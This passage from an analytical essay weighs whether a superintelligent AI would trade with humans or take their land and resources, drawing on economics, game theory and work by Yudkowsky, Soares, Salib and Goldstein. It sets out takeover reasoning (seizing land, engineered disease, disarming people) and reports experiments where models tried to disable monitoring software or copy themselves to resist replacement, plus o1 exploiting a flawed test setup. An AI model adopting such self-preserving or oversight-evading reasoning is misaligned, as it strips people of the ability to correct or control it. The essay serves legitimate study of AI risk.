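The early decline in horse numbers was less violent than in Yudkowsky's version of the story, where horses go to glue factories. Federally inspected slaughterhouses accounted for only about 6 percent of the fall in 1940, so most of it probably came from farmers not replacing animals that died. By 1956 the figure was 49 percent, and most of the meat became dog and cat food.

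Demand for horses also grew for a long time before it collapsed. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but they brought so much traffic to their stations that Britain had about four times as many horses working in transport in 1901 as in 1851. Horses lost this work too when motor vehicles and tractors took over nearly all of their jobs. AI has so far resembled the railway more than the tractor, which may be why economists' past experience with automation is reassuring and why it might mislead them.

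Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, gives three reasons why people would do better than horses did. The first is that AIs won't be perfect substitutes for people. A perfect substitute has the same advantage in every task, as engines roughly had over horses. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so an extra human economist would free AIs to write a lot of software. Tabarrok also notes that workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes, and he expects people and AIs to differ even more.

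Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily employers switch from one input to another when relative prices change. It is a little under 2 between workers with and without degrees, and infinite between perfect substitutes. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. If AI could replace people only as readily as graduates can replace non-graduates, wages in the model would rise while labour's share fell. It is uncertain whether the elasticity would stay that low as AI and robots improved.

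Critics replied that buyers will accept an imperfect substitute if it is cheaper. Farmers bought tractors even though horses could steer themselves, heal from small injuries and reproduce, and tractors couldn't. If an AI that did every job better than a person could run on 10 watts, the 100 watts that keep one person alive would power ten of them. Tabarrok's point about specialisation is still correct, but it concerns how much people produce, and he concedes that the price of what they produce might fall faster than their output grows.

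His second reason is that people can use new tools. A farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't, so technology raised the farmer's output but not the horse's. This has been the main reason for two centuries of rising wages. New tools would keep raising wages for as long as a person with a machine did better than the machine alone, but that advantage can disappear, as it did in chess.

The third reason is that people own the AIs and will spend the profits on things that people make, such as restaurant meals, handmade goods and live performances. Tractor owners, by contrast, did not spend their profits on horses. This is probably the strongest of the three reasons if people remain in charge, because it doesn't depend on people having any particular skill, only on their being human. But a misaligned AI that owned itself would spend its income on whatever it wanted, and one that wanted only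 to make paperclips would not buy restaurant meals. People would then sell mostly to one another, and what they could afford would depend on the land and other property they still held.

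## Taking from humans instead of trading with them

People might not keep that land and property, because an AI can get what someone owns by taking it as well as by buying it. An AI that was indifferent to people would choose whichever left it better off. It would take when

value of what people hold − cost of taking it > gains from continued trade

Value here means value to the AI, so a wheat field is valued for the solar panels it could hold. The cost of taking includes weapons, whatever the fighting destroys, and the chance of losing. The gains from trade are what people's goods and work are worth to the AI, minus what it pays for them, for as long as the trade would last.

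The earlier figures for land suggest that someone who works 40 hours a week replaces less than half of the computing that the land feeding them could power. The AI would therefore gain more from taking the land than from trading, even if it paid the person only in food and kept everything they produced. In Restrepo's model, the AI would gain almost nothing from the trade, because competition makes AIs pay people what it would cost to replace them. If these rough numbers are right, the person keeps the land only if taking it is expensive.

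### The line about atoms

Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms comes from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machines that can build things atom by atom. This AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, so it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. The rearrangement would kill everyone unless the AI had chosen it with people in mind. His remark about atoms means that an AI could kill people without any ill will, because it had another use for the matter in their bodies.

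The economist Caplan (2016) quotes a later version, in which Yudkowsky says that an AI that wants paperclips doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". The later wording is better because a person's body is a very small part of that cost.

Eight billion people averaging 50 kg weigh about 400 million tonnes in total, and the Earth weighs about 15 trillion times as much. Those people's bodies contain around 70 million tonnes of carbon, less than people release from fossil fuels every three days. An AI that wanted atoms could get them from rock, seawater and air without having to capture people.

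The land that people use could supply far more energy than their bodies. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, more than a third of all land. At the modest efficiency assumed earlier, solar panels on that area would deliver about 29,000 exajoules (EJ) of electricity a year, or 48 times the world's present energy supply. Every hour and a half, the panels would deliver as much energy as an AI could get by burning everyone's bodies. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also focus on energy in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warning that AIs could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, which would make human survival unlikely.

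Soares adds that an indifferent AI could get energy from both the Sun and living things, as long as a forest yielded more energy than the AI spent collecting the wood. By a rough estimate, all living things contain about 20,000 EJ of energy. That is less than the panels would deliver in a year, but it would meet the world's current energy demand for more than 30 years.

An AI could also kill people without taking anything from them, by overheating the planet. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. That much heat is about 90 times the energy people use now. An industry that ran on its own reactors and doubled every year would reach that level in six or seven years. Three or four years later, the warming would be around 7 °C.

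### Earth's share of the Sun

Heat is one reason an AI with very large ambitions would move its industry into space, where it could use far more of the Sun's energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out in 2013 how machines could build such a swarm by taking Mercury apart. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more collectors, and the cycle would repeat every five years. Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass moved in the last four.

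If the collectors orbited the Sun at Mercury's distance and covered every direction, they would block the light to Earth. On this schedule, people would notice almost nothing for 27 years and lose a few percent of their sunlight in the 28th. They would lose nearly all the rest in the last two or three years. Plants would then stop growing and the surface would freeze within months, though the oceans would take centuries to freeze through.

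Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In his 2024 reply, Yudkowsky points out that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't do it just because he is rich. The stranger couldn't sell him an Oreo for $77 either, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

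The $77 is the value of the light that hits Earth. Leaving a hole in the swarm would cost much more, because the Sun is a wide disc, and a hole at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 km across for people to see the whole Sun. That is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, or $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune. The hole would also have to follow Earth around its orbit. If the builders didn't want to keep steering collectors out of the way, they could leave a permanent band empty, which would give up 0.7 percent of the output, or $1.3 billion.

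The AI could lower the price by adding collectors farther out to catch the light that came through the hole and missed Earth, or by closing the hole and lighting Earth with lamps. The lamp design would cost about $230 if a third of the energy the AI collected came back out as light. Keeping only the people would cost even less, because the 800 gigawatts that eight billion bodies use is worth a small fraction of a cent on this scale, or about 12 cents if the food comes from wheat fields. Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on the exact price, but an AI would have to do some extra work to reach the lower prices.

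All of this assumes that an AI would want the energy of a whole star. Yudkowsky thinks market pressure leads toward AIs that would. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's setup, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy output the secret text the model was looking for.

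The test is good evidence that training produces persistence, but weaker evidence that it produces an unlimited appetite, since o1 was still doing the task its testers had set. Yudkowsky relies on a general argument for the second claim. He argues that even if an AI comes out of training with a hundred different wants, one is enough to make its appetite unlimited if a little more energy would always help satisfy it.

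### A slight reason to spare people

An AI might also spare humanity because doing so would take so little. If it took less than a billionth of the AI's resources, even a very weak preference for human survival would be enough. Paul Christiano, who researches how to give AIs the goals their makers intend, has argued along these lines in online exchanges with Soares.

An AI's wealth makes it more likely to spare humans if it cares about them, but not if it only has a use for them. Someone who wants an old friend to stay alive isn't looking for a replacement, so even mild affection is enough if keeping the friend alive takes very little. Someone who wants an Oreo will buy the cheapest one, however rich they are. Likewise, an AI that values people only for their work will keep them only if that work is worth more than anything else it could get from the sunlight that Earth receives. Yudkowsky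 compares that sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Arnault could easily give away but would only if he wanted to.

It is hard to say how likely a slight preference is. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, most of which assumes that people matter, and their developers then train them to be considerate. Some of that concern for people might survive in a superintelligence. Soares thinks making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human values in full, because the AI would have to like people more than anything else it could build from the same materials, such as puppets designed to suit its tastes. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so both views are guesses about how well the effects of training would last.

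A slight preference might also produce something people wouldn't want. Jeff Bezos paid to recover Apollo rocket engines from the floor of the Atlantic, and they are now in museums. An AI with a similar interest in humanity might be content to store everyone's brain scans, as the AI in AI 2027 does with the people it kills.

### Ants and better trading partners

A common reply to people who expect AIs to trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this reply is wrong about ants. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) lists many jobs people would gladly hire ants to do, such as cleaning the outsides of tall buildings, digging a tunnel for a garden pipe and checking walls for smoke.

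She also estimates what the ants would charge. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so $5 might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than that in crumbs. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour, so the ants could clean the floor at a price that suited both sides, even though floor cleaning is one of the jobs where they have the least advantage.

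Grace thinks people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what the job is or what they would get for doing it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. With even a few shared words, people could offer a plate of honey in the garden to any colony that left the kitchen. The ants would live, and the householder would save money on poison. AIs and people can already talk to each other, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply to them.

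Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. People would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people, though she expects people to keep a number of niche uses for a while.

The honey bargain would probably last longest, because it requires no skill from people, who would only have to move out of the way. But just as a householder would never pay more for it than the price of poison, an AI would never pay people more to move than it would cost to remove them. The bargain could also fail because some people would refuse to go, or would take the payment and come back.

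Communication doesn't always lead to trade either. People can give orders and rewards to dogs and horses, but they own and breed them instead of bargaining with them. If a dog is bad at its job, its owner can get another, and breeders have spent thousands of years making dogs better at what people want.

Soares goes further and argues that an AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner. People don't know how to take cattle apart and rebuild them as something more useful, so they haven't, but they are already trying to grow meat without the cow. As before, the land matters more than the atoms, because the land that feeds one person could instead supply 5,500 watts of electricity, enough to run about ten humanoid robots at 500 watts each.

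This is a strong objection to any hope that trade would last indefinitely. It has less force while robots can't yet do the person's job, because an AI that took the land would also lose the person's work.

### When taking is expensive

An AI also has reason to trade if it might lose a fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of defeating people. They argue that current law pushes such AIs and people into conflict.

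Under that law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company will want to replace it. The AI has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Police and governments would take the company's side, so the AI has reason to disable them too. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game with these payoffs:

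| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although both would have preferred 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, then make another deal the next day. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies can. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

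The model leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to a limited total. That total is above 5,000 only if the discount is less than 0.06 percent per exchange. With one exchange a day, an AI could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer to trade. With one a year, it would have to be extremely patient. A risk of being shut down has the same effect as impatience, so an AI that expected its makers to replace it soon would still have reason to attack.

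A second problem is that the winner gets only the 5,000 in the model, while traders can keep earning forever. In reality, the winner could use the captured land and factories to produce more. If Soares is right, it could also build its own trading partners. The outcome then depends on whether people are better partners than their replacements, and the model assumes they are.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge some of the limits. If an AI were short of energy, which people also need, they expect it to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it were short of chips, it might instead pay people well to look after its servers. Even with contracts, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing the AI that people intend to keep their side of the bargain.

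They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support that idea, but in both cases neither side could easily have replaced the other.

Yudkowsky's example is closer to what people would face. Europeans traded with Native Americans but still took their land, because Europeans valued the land more than the trade. The Cherokee had farms and a written constitution, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The army drove them out six years later, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

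In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue that American settlers and Native Americans usually negotiated over land when both sides stood to lose a lot by fighting. Battles became more common once the United States had a large standing army, which made it easier for settlers to take land by force.

Salib and Goldstein use an example to show why this matters for AI. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gave them more than that. People could demand up to 60 percent. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect 98 percent from fighting, and people could demand no more than 2 percent. That would still be plenty to live on. But the deal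 would last only if the AI kept to it as its chances of winning improved further, and no court could force it to do so.

According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI would have to be very powerful to ignore what it would lose in a war. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave resources intact, and work before people could destroy what they were about to lose. In a footnote, they suggest that people could increase those losses with a system that automatically destroyed valuable resources if an AI took over, much as Russia's "Dead Hand" was meant to launch nuclear missiles after the country's leaders had died.

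An AI may not need almost unlimited power to take from humans instead of trading with them. An engineered disease doesn't require that much power, and it kills people without damaging power stations or chip factories. It might also spread before anyone knew who had released it. The AI in AI 2027 kills nearly everyone this way. Such a disease would be a poor weapon, though, for an AI that still needed human workers.

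Trade could help an AI become strong enough to take from humans instead, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on becoming more intelligent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, or to keep their activities private. An AI with money and property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it from breaking these rules. Under present law, an AI that already expects deletion has little to fear from further punishment. Fines would stop working if an AI secretly became strong enough to take what it wanted.

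### Property rules among AIs

The economist Robin Hanson argues that law could protect people even if they were neither useful nor strong. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to obey the law and respect their savings. Hanson thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves.

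The argument works best if there are many AIs with different goals. Each would need some assurance that the others wouldn't rob it. If a group of AIs seized everything people owned, weaker AIs might wonder whether they were next, and all of them would have to spend more on defence. An AI that didn't care about people might still leave their property alone to avoid that.

Salib and Goldstein mention a case that partly supports Hanson's argument. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to anyone it imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. Robbing one group thus damaged trade for everyone. But the Inquisition carried on, because it kept the money and others bore most of the losses.

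The law can also protect some groups and not others. American settlers had secure titles to land that they or their government had taken from Native Americans, and taking more land did not make them afraid of losing their own farms. AIs could draw a similar line between themselves and people. The line would be easy to see, and an AI clearly on the protected side could take from humans without needing to worry about its own property.

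If most AIs were copies of one system with the same goals, they would hardly need property law to live together. Salib and Goldstein think there may be only one such actor when human-level AI first appears. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs settle their rivalry by merging. The protection Hanson describes would therefore depend on AIs remaining varied and finding it harder to agree on a new law than to keep the old one.

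### People as a danger

People could also try to stop an AI, so removing them would eliminate that threat as well as free their land. The threat alone can be reason enough for an AI that has no use for the land.

The company in Salib and Goldstein's model is one such danger, since it wants to switch the AI off. They cite experiments in which AI models learned that their developers planned to replace them with systems that had different goals. Some models tried to disable the software that monitored them or copy themselves to another server. The researchers had designed the tests to create this conflict, so the results show that models can reason this way but provide little evidence of how often they would.

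Soares worries more about what people might build next. People who have made one superintelligence can probably make another, and the second could be a serious rival to the first even if people could not. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make everything it builds safe against their next AI.

Even a very small risk from humans would outweigh the resources an AI would give up by sparing Earth. If leaving people alone carried a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI would lose everything, the expected loss would be more than twice Earth's share of the sunlight. A patient AI with plans for the whole galaxy might care more about that risk than about farmland.

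However, an AI could remove the danger without killing anyone. Building a superintelligence takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. An AI that controlled those factories and the existing data centres could stop anyone from building a rival while people went on farming and trading. It would have to keep watching them, but a superintelligence could probably do this with very few resources. The threat therefore gives an AI a strong reason to take power away from people, but a reason to kill them only if watching them takes more resources or seems less reliable than killing them.

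The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads make it dangerous for an AI to attack people, but also give it a reason to disarm them. Salib and Goldstein assume that the side that strikes first has the advantage and that a limited attack would only invite retaliation, so an AI that attacked at all would try to win completely. The weapons would be a good reason to keep trading unless the AI could destroy or disable them all at once, in which case it would have a reason to strike before people found a way to protect them.

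## Humans as a source of information and as a reserve

Besides land and labour, people have information that an AI might want, in what they know and how they behave. AI developers already collect a lot of it. A language model starts by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model on good answers that people have written to questions, and on people's grades of the model's own answers.

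The text was almost free, because people had written it for other reasons and supported themselves while writing it. An AI that needed a steady supply of new text would have a reason to keep writers alive, unless it could find a substitute.

### Models that learn from other models

Early experiments with the obvious substitute, text written by AI, went badly. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described what they called model collapse. When each model learns from the output of the one before, the models first lose rare cases and eventually produce text that barely resembles the original.

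The researchers took OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the real one. They trained the next model on that dataset, had that model write another dataset, and repeated this for nine generations.

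The researchers measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34 on real text. Models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

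Rare things disappear first. For example, suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and each model learns from a thousand sentences written by its predecessor. The chance that none of those sentences contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, no later model can recover the fact, because the text it learns from no longer contains it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained small models on short stories for children and had each model write a new set of stories. If the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation made more errors. If the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this test were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

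They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler kind of model. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but with accumulation, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² times the first round's error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that first error. Even with accumulation, image models trained on photographs of faces stopped producing glasses and accessories, though the faces still varied in major features such as gender.

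Part of the disagreement was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. They concluded that developers can easily avoid several of the worst scenarios, many of which assume that someone deletes all the real data after every round, but that the threat to rare cases is real.

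The protection comes from the original data. This matters for an AI deciding whether to keep people, because it can keep the data after the people who wrote it are dead. The data won't include anything people would have written later, but new slang and opinions are mainly useful for dealing with the people who have them.

### Synthetic text and automatic marking

Developers have since moved a long way towards synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or another program has generated. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that computing power is growing faster than the supply of good human text. Two technical reports from the same year show how much synthetic text developers now use:

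- For the data behind Trinity Large, a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Most came from rephrasing web pages.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Nobody checked most of the mathematical solutions against reference answers or ran the code. The main difficulty was keeping the text varied, since at that scale it easily falls into a few repetitive patterns.

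Human text still helps in training language models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With plenty of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks was worse. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and their projections suggest that bigger models tolerate less synthetic text.

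The human share of training data can be very small, at least for a small model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a wholly synthetic training set generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, less than 1 percent of the English edition. A 600-million-parameter model learned more successfully from it than from web data. Creating AI from nothing would take more than 50,000 articles, because the models that wrote the synthetic text must have learned from far more human writing, but an AI assessing whether it still needs people already has those models.

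The other big change is automatic grading. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training favours whatever worked. For a programming task, the grader can run the code. The model can therefore discover methods that nobody demonstrated to it.

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who build or use such tasks. Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000 each, somewhat less than the estimated $2,400 a developer spends on computing to train a model on one. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes, so several buyers want an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. One researcher suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. The people who write tasks therefore have to keep finding things that the newest model can't do. It is also hard to stop models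 from cheating the graders, and to stop contractors from having an AI write the tasks.

### What people can still sell

Demand for human expertise is nevertheless at a peak. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, to produce training data. Lawyers are at the top of the pay range, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* puts the average AI trainer's pay at $31 an hour. Mercor's chief executive says that developers want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply.

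The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) follows Katya, who lost her work in content marketing to AI and then took a job training it. She wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Companies have spent billions of dollars on lists like hers because a program can't test an advertisement by running it, as it can with code. The client cancelled the project within days of her starting.

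Some of this demand exists because people still have knowledge that the models lack, but that part is shrinking. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and sees the answer half an hour later.

The rest of the demand may last longer because it concerns what people want. A lawyer who grades a contract judges whether a client or a court would accept it, and a superintelligence might still have to ask people about that. But it would ask only if it cared about the answer. Developers care because they sell to people. An AI with no human customers and no goal that depended on human approval could ignore Katya's list.

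### Curiosity, truth and simplicity

In a television interview in April 2023, Elon Musk said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared this to people's treatment of chimpanzees, which they could hunt to extinction but don't. Musk founded the company xAI that year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the company's plan for human survival as building an AI that cares as much as possible about truth and curiosity.

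Humans' treatment of chimpanzees isn't very reassuring. Chimpanzees are endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests. For decades, American scientists who were interested in them kept them in laboratories and infected them with hepatitis.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about simplicity. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he believed that an AI that liked to make things as simple as possible would love humans, because humans are so good at simplifying. His theory of curiosity, which he developed from 1990 onwards, makes the idea more precise. In this theory, a curious agent stores its observations in as few bits as it can, and its reward is the number of bits it saves when it discovers a new pattern.

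The first million digits of pi, for example, look random and take about 415,000 bytes to store. An agent that discovers how to calculate them can replace them with a program of less than a thousand bytes. It gets a large reward for the discovery and nothing for looking at the same digits again. Pure noise gives no reward either, since it has no pattern to find. An agent like this would therefore study people for as long as it was learning to predict them, then turn to something else. Human simplifiers would be useful only if they found patterns that the AI couldn't find faster by itself.

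*AI Needs Us?*, an essay on an online forum, makes almost the opposite case, that people are valuable because nobody can simplify them. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a given piece of data. If the shortest complete description of a person is as long as the person's life, no model can replace the person. The essay's illustration comes from the novelist Iain M. Banks, who wrote of a superintelligent spaceship that can't predict where a snooker ball will end up after more than six collisions. The author concedes that a rough model of humanity might do for everyday purposes, but argues that it would miss the rare events and unexpected inventions that matter most. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would therefore keep people and watch them.

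One reader objected that the same reasoning would lead the AI to turn everything, including people, into computers that calculate pi, since nobody can know further digits of pi without calculating them. The author answered that an AI would prefer to study complex things, and people are more complex than pi. This answer fails because complexity of this kind is very common. An exact description of the molecules in a litre of air would take more than 10²³ bits, and nobody preserves air for that reason. Whatever is truly unpredictable about people is noise by Schmidhuber's standard.

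The essay also points out that simulated people might be conscious if the simulation were accurate enough, in which case switching it off would kill them. This would trouble only an AI that cared about people.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general reply in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the online supplement to their book. They doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity. Chess programs win without any equivalent of a human player's determination, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses because the results were useful. If it did want fascinating minds to study, it could build them, and by almost any standard the most fascinating possible minds would not be human. Their objection to symmetry also applies to truth, since an AI that simply wanted more true statements could produce endless arithmetic.

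This argument is convincing for an AI that wants interesting minds in general, but weaker for one that wants to know how intelligence arises in nature, because a mind the AI designed can't provide evidence about that. Humans are the only known species to have evolved the ability to build computers. An AI that destroyed all trace of them would lose evidence it couldn't replace, and a cautious one would preserve that evidence until it was sure it had no further questions. But much of the evidence is in genomes, fossils, brains and libraries, which the AI could preserve without keeping anyone alive.

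### Samples, scans and frozen brains

Even an AI that wanted to observe living people wouldn't need all of them. Pollsters can estimate an opinion to within about 3 percentage points by asking 1,000 people, and the required sample barely changes with the size of the country. Observing rare events requires a much larger sample. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens to one person in a million, an AI would have to watch about 3 million people for their whole lives, which is less than 0.04 percent of humanity.

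A patient AI could also make up for having few people by observing them for longer. Observing events that happen to one person in a billion would take 3 billion lives, but an island of 3 million people would provide that many in about 70,000 years. But some events, such as the Second World War or the building of the internet, need a society of more than 3 million people.

The living conditions of humans kept for study would depend on what the AI wanted to learn. A reader of *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets where people live ordinary lives under a sky that is fake beyond a certain distance. An AI studying natural behaviour would have reason to leave its subjects alone, but one studying disease or fear would treat them more like laboratory mice. It also might not keep them all alive, just as laboratories freeze embryos or sperm from mouse strains in low demand and let the colonies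 die out.

An AI could store people much more compactly than that. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and recording where each one leads and how strong it is would take about 10 bytes, so each person would need about one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes). In 2017 researchers stored data in DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the wiring of one brain would fit in about 5 milligrams and the wiring of all eight billion in about 37 tonnes, or a few lorry loads. If kept cold and dry, the DNA would last for thousands of years without the 800 gigawatts of food that living people need.

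Nobody can make such a record yet. The most detailed map of human brain tissue, which researchers at Harvard and Google published in 2024, covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain. Nobody knows whether the wiring alone would be enough to revive a person or predict what they would do, either. An AI that was unsure could keep the brains themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with an interest in history might preserve people's brains "in amber", or store a file of how their atoms were arranged.

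An AI can't learn from a record how people would react to something new, unless it can run the record as a simulation. Another reader of the forum essay thought an AI would need some real people to check such simulations against, but only until the simulations were accurate. The author replied that the checking would never end, because real people would always surprise the AI. That may be true, but each surprise would have to be worth more to the AI than another use of the land people occupy, and surprises would probably become rarer as the simulations improved.

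### A backup for the machines

Vinge thought machines would find it hard to remove every dependency on people, but another of his arguments suggests that people would be useful as a kind of backup even if the machines succeeded. He told the same interviewer that if all the machines disappeared, people would build up to a technological singularity again, because it is in their nature.

A good backup has to survive whatever destroys the original. People and machines fail in different ways. A violent solar storm or a bug in software that all the machines share might stop the machines and leave farmers alive, whereas a plague would kill people and leave the machines running. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so even a one-in-a-billion chance that people would rescue the AI's plans would justify leaving Earth its sunlight.

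The chance is the product of several others. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every machine fails, a 1 in 2 chance that people survive the event, a 1 in 10 chance that they ever rebuild advanced computers, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the new AI wants what the old one wanted. Survivors may not rebuild because people lived for some 300,000 years without an industrial revolution and have since used up the coal that was easiest to reach. These invented figures give a chance of 5 in a billion, about 11 times Earth's share of the sunlight.

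The last figure in that product is the most doubtful. An AI that wanted paperclips wouldn't care about a second singularity unless it led to paperclips. It could leave a copy of itself in a vault with instructions for switching it on, but people who remembered the first singularity might well refuse to follow them.

People who can rebuild AI can also build a rival to the existing one. On these figures, if the chance of their building a successful rival were above 5 in a billion, the backup would do the AI more harm than good. The AI could reduce the danger by keeping people at a Stone Age level, but then a rescue might take 10,000 years or more. Instead of keeping people, it could put dormant machines on the Moon, in deep mines and on distant probes, where no single disaster was likely to reach them all. These machines would restart sooner than people could rebuild the AI, and they would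 already have its goals.

Vinge's backup would need thousands of people rather than billions. Conservation biologists have often used 500 breeding adults as a rough minimum for keeping a population genetically healthy in the long run, which might mean a few thousand people in all. But a group that small would be busy growing food, and a larger population spread across several places would recover faster and be harder to wipe out. The people would have to be healthy, have children and be able to feed themselves without machines.

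A reserve against the failure of machines has to consist of living people who can manage without them. Frozen embryos wouldn't work, because somebody has to thaw them, carry them to term and raise the children, and machines that could do all that after a disaster could probably repair other machines too. The reserve would be most valuable in the first years after the AI became self-sufficient, before it had spread its machines out or learned whether they could run for decades without human help.

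### Aliens and other buyers

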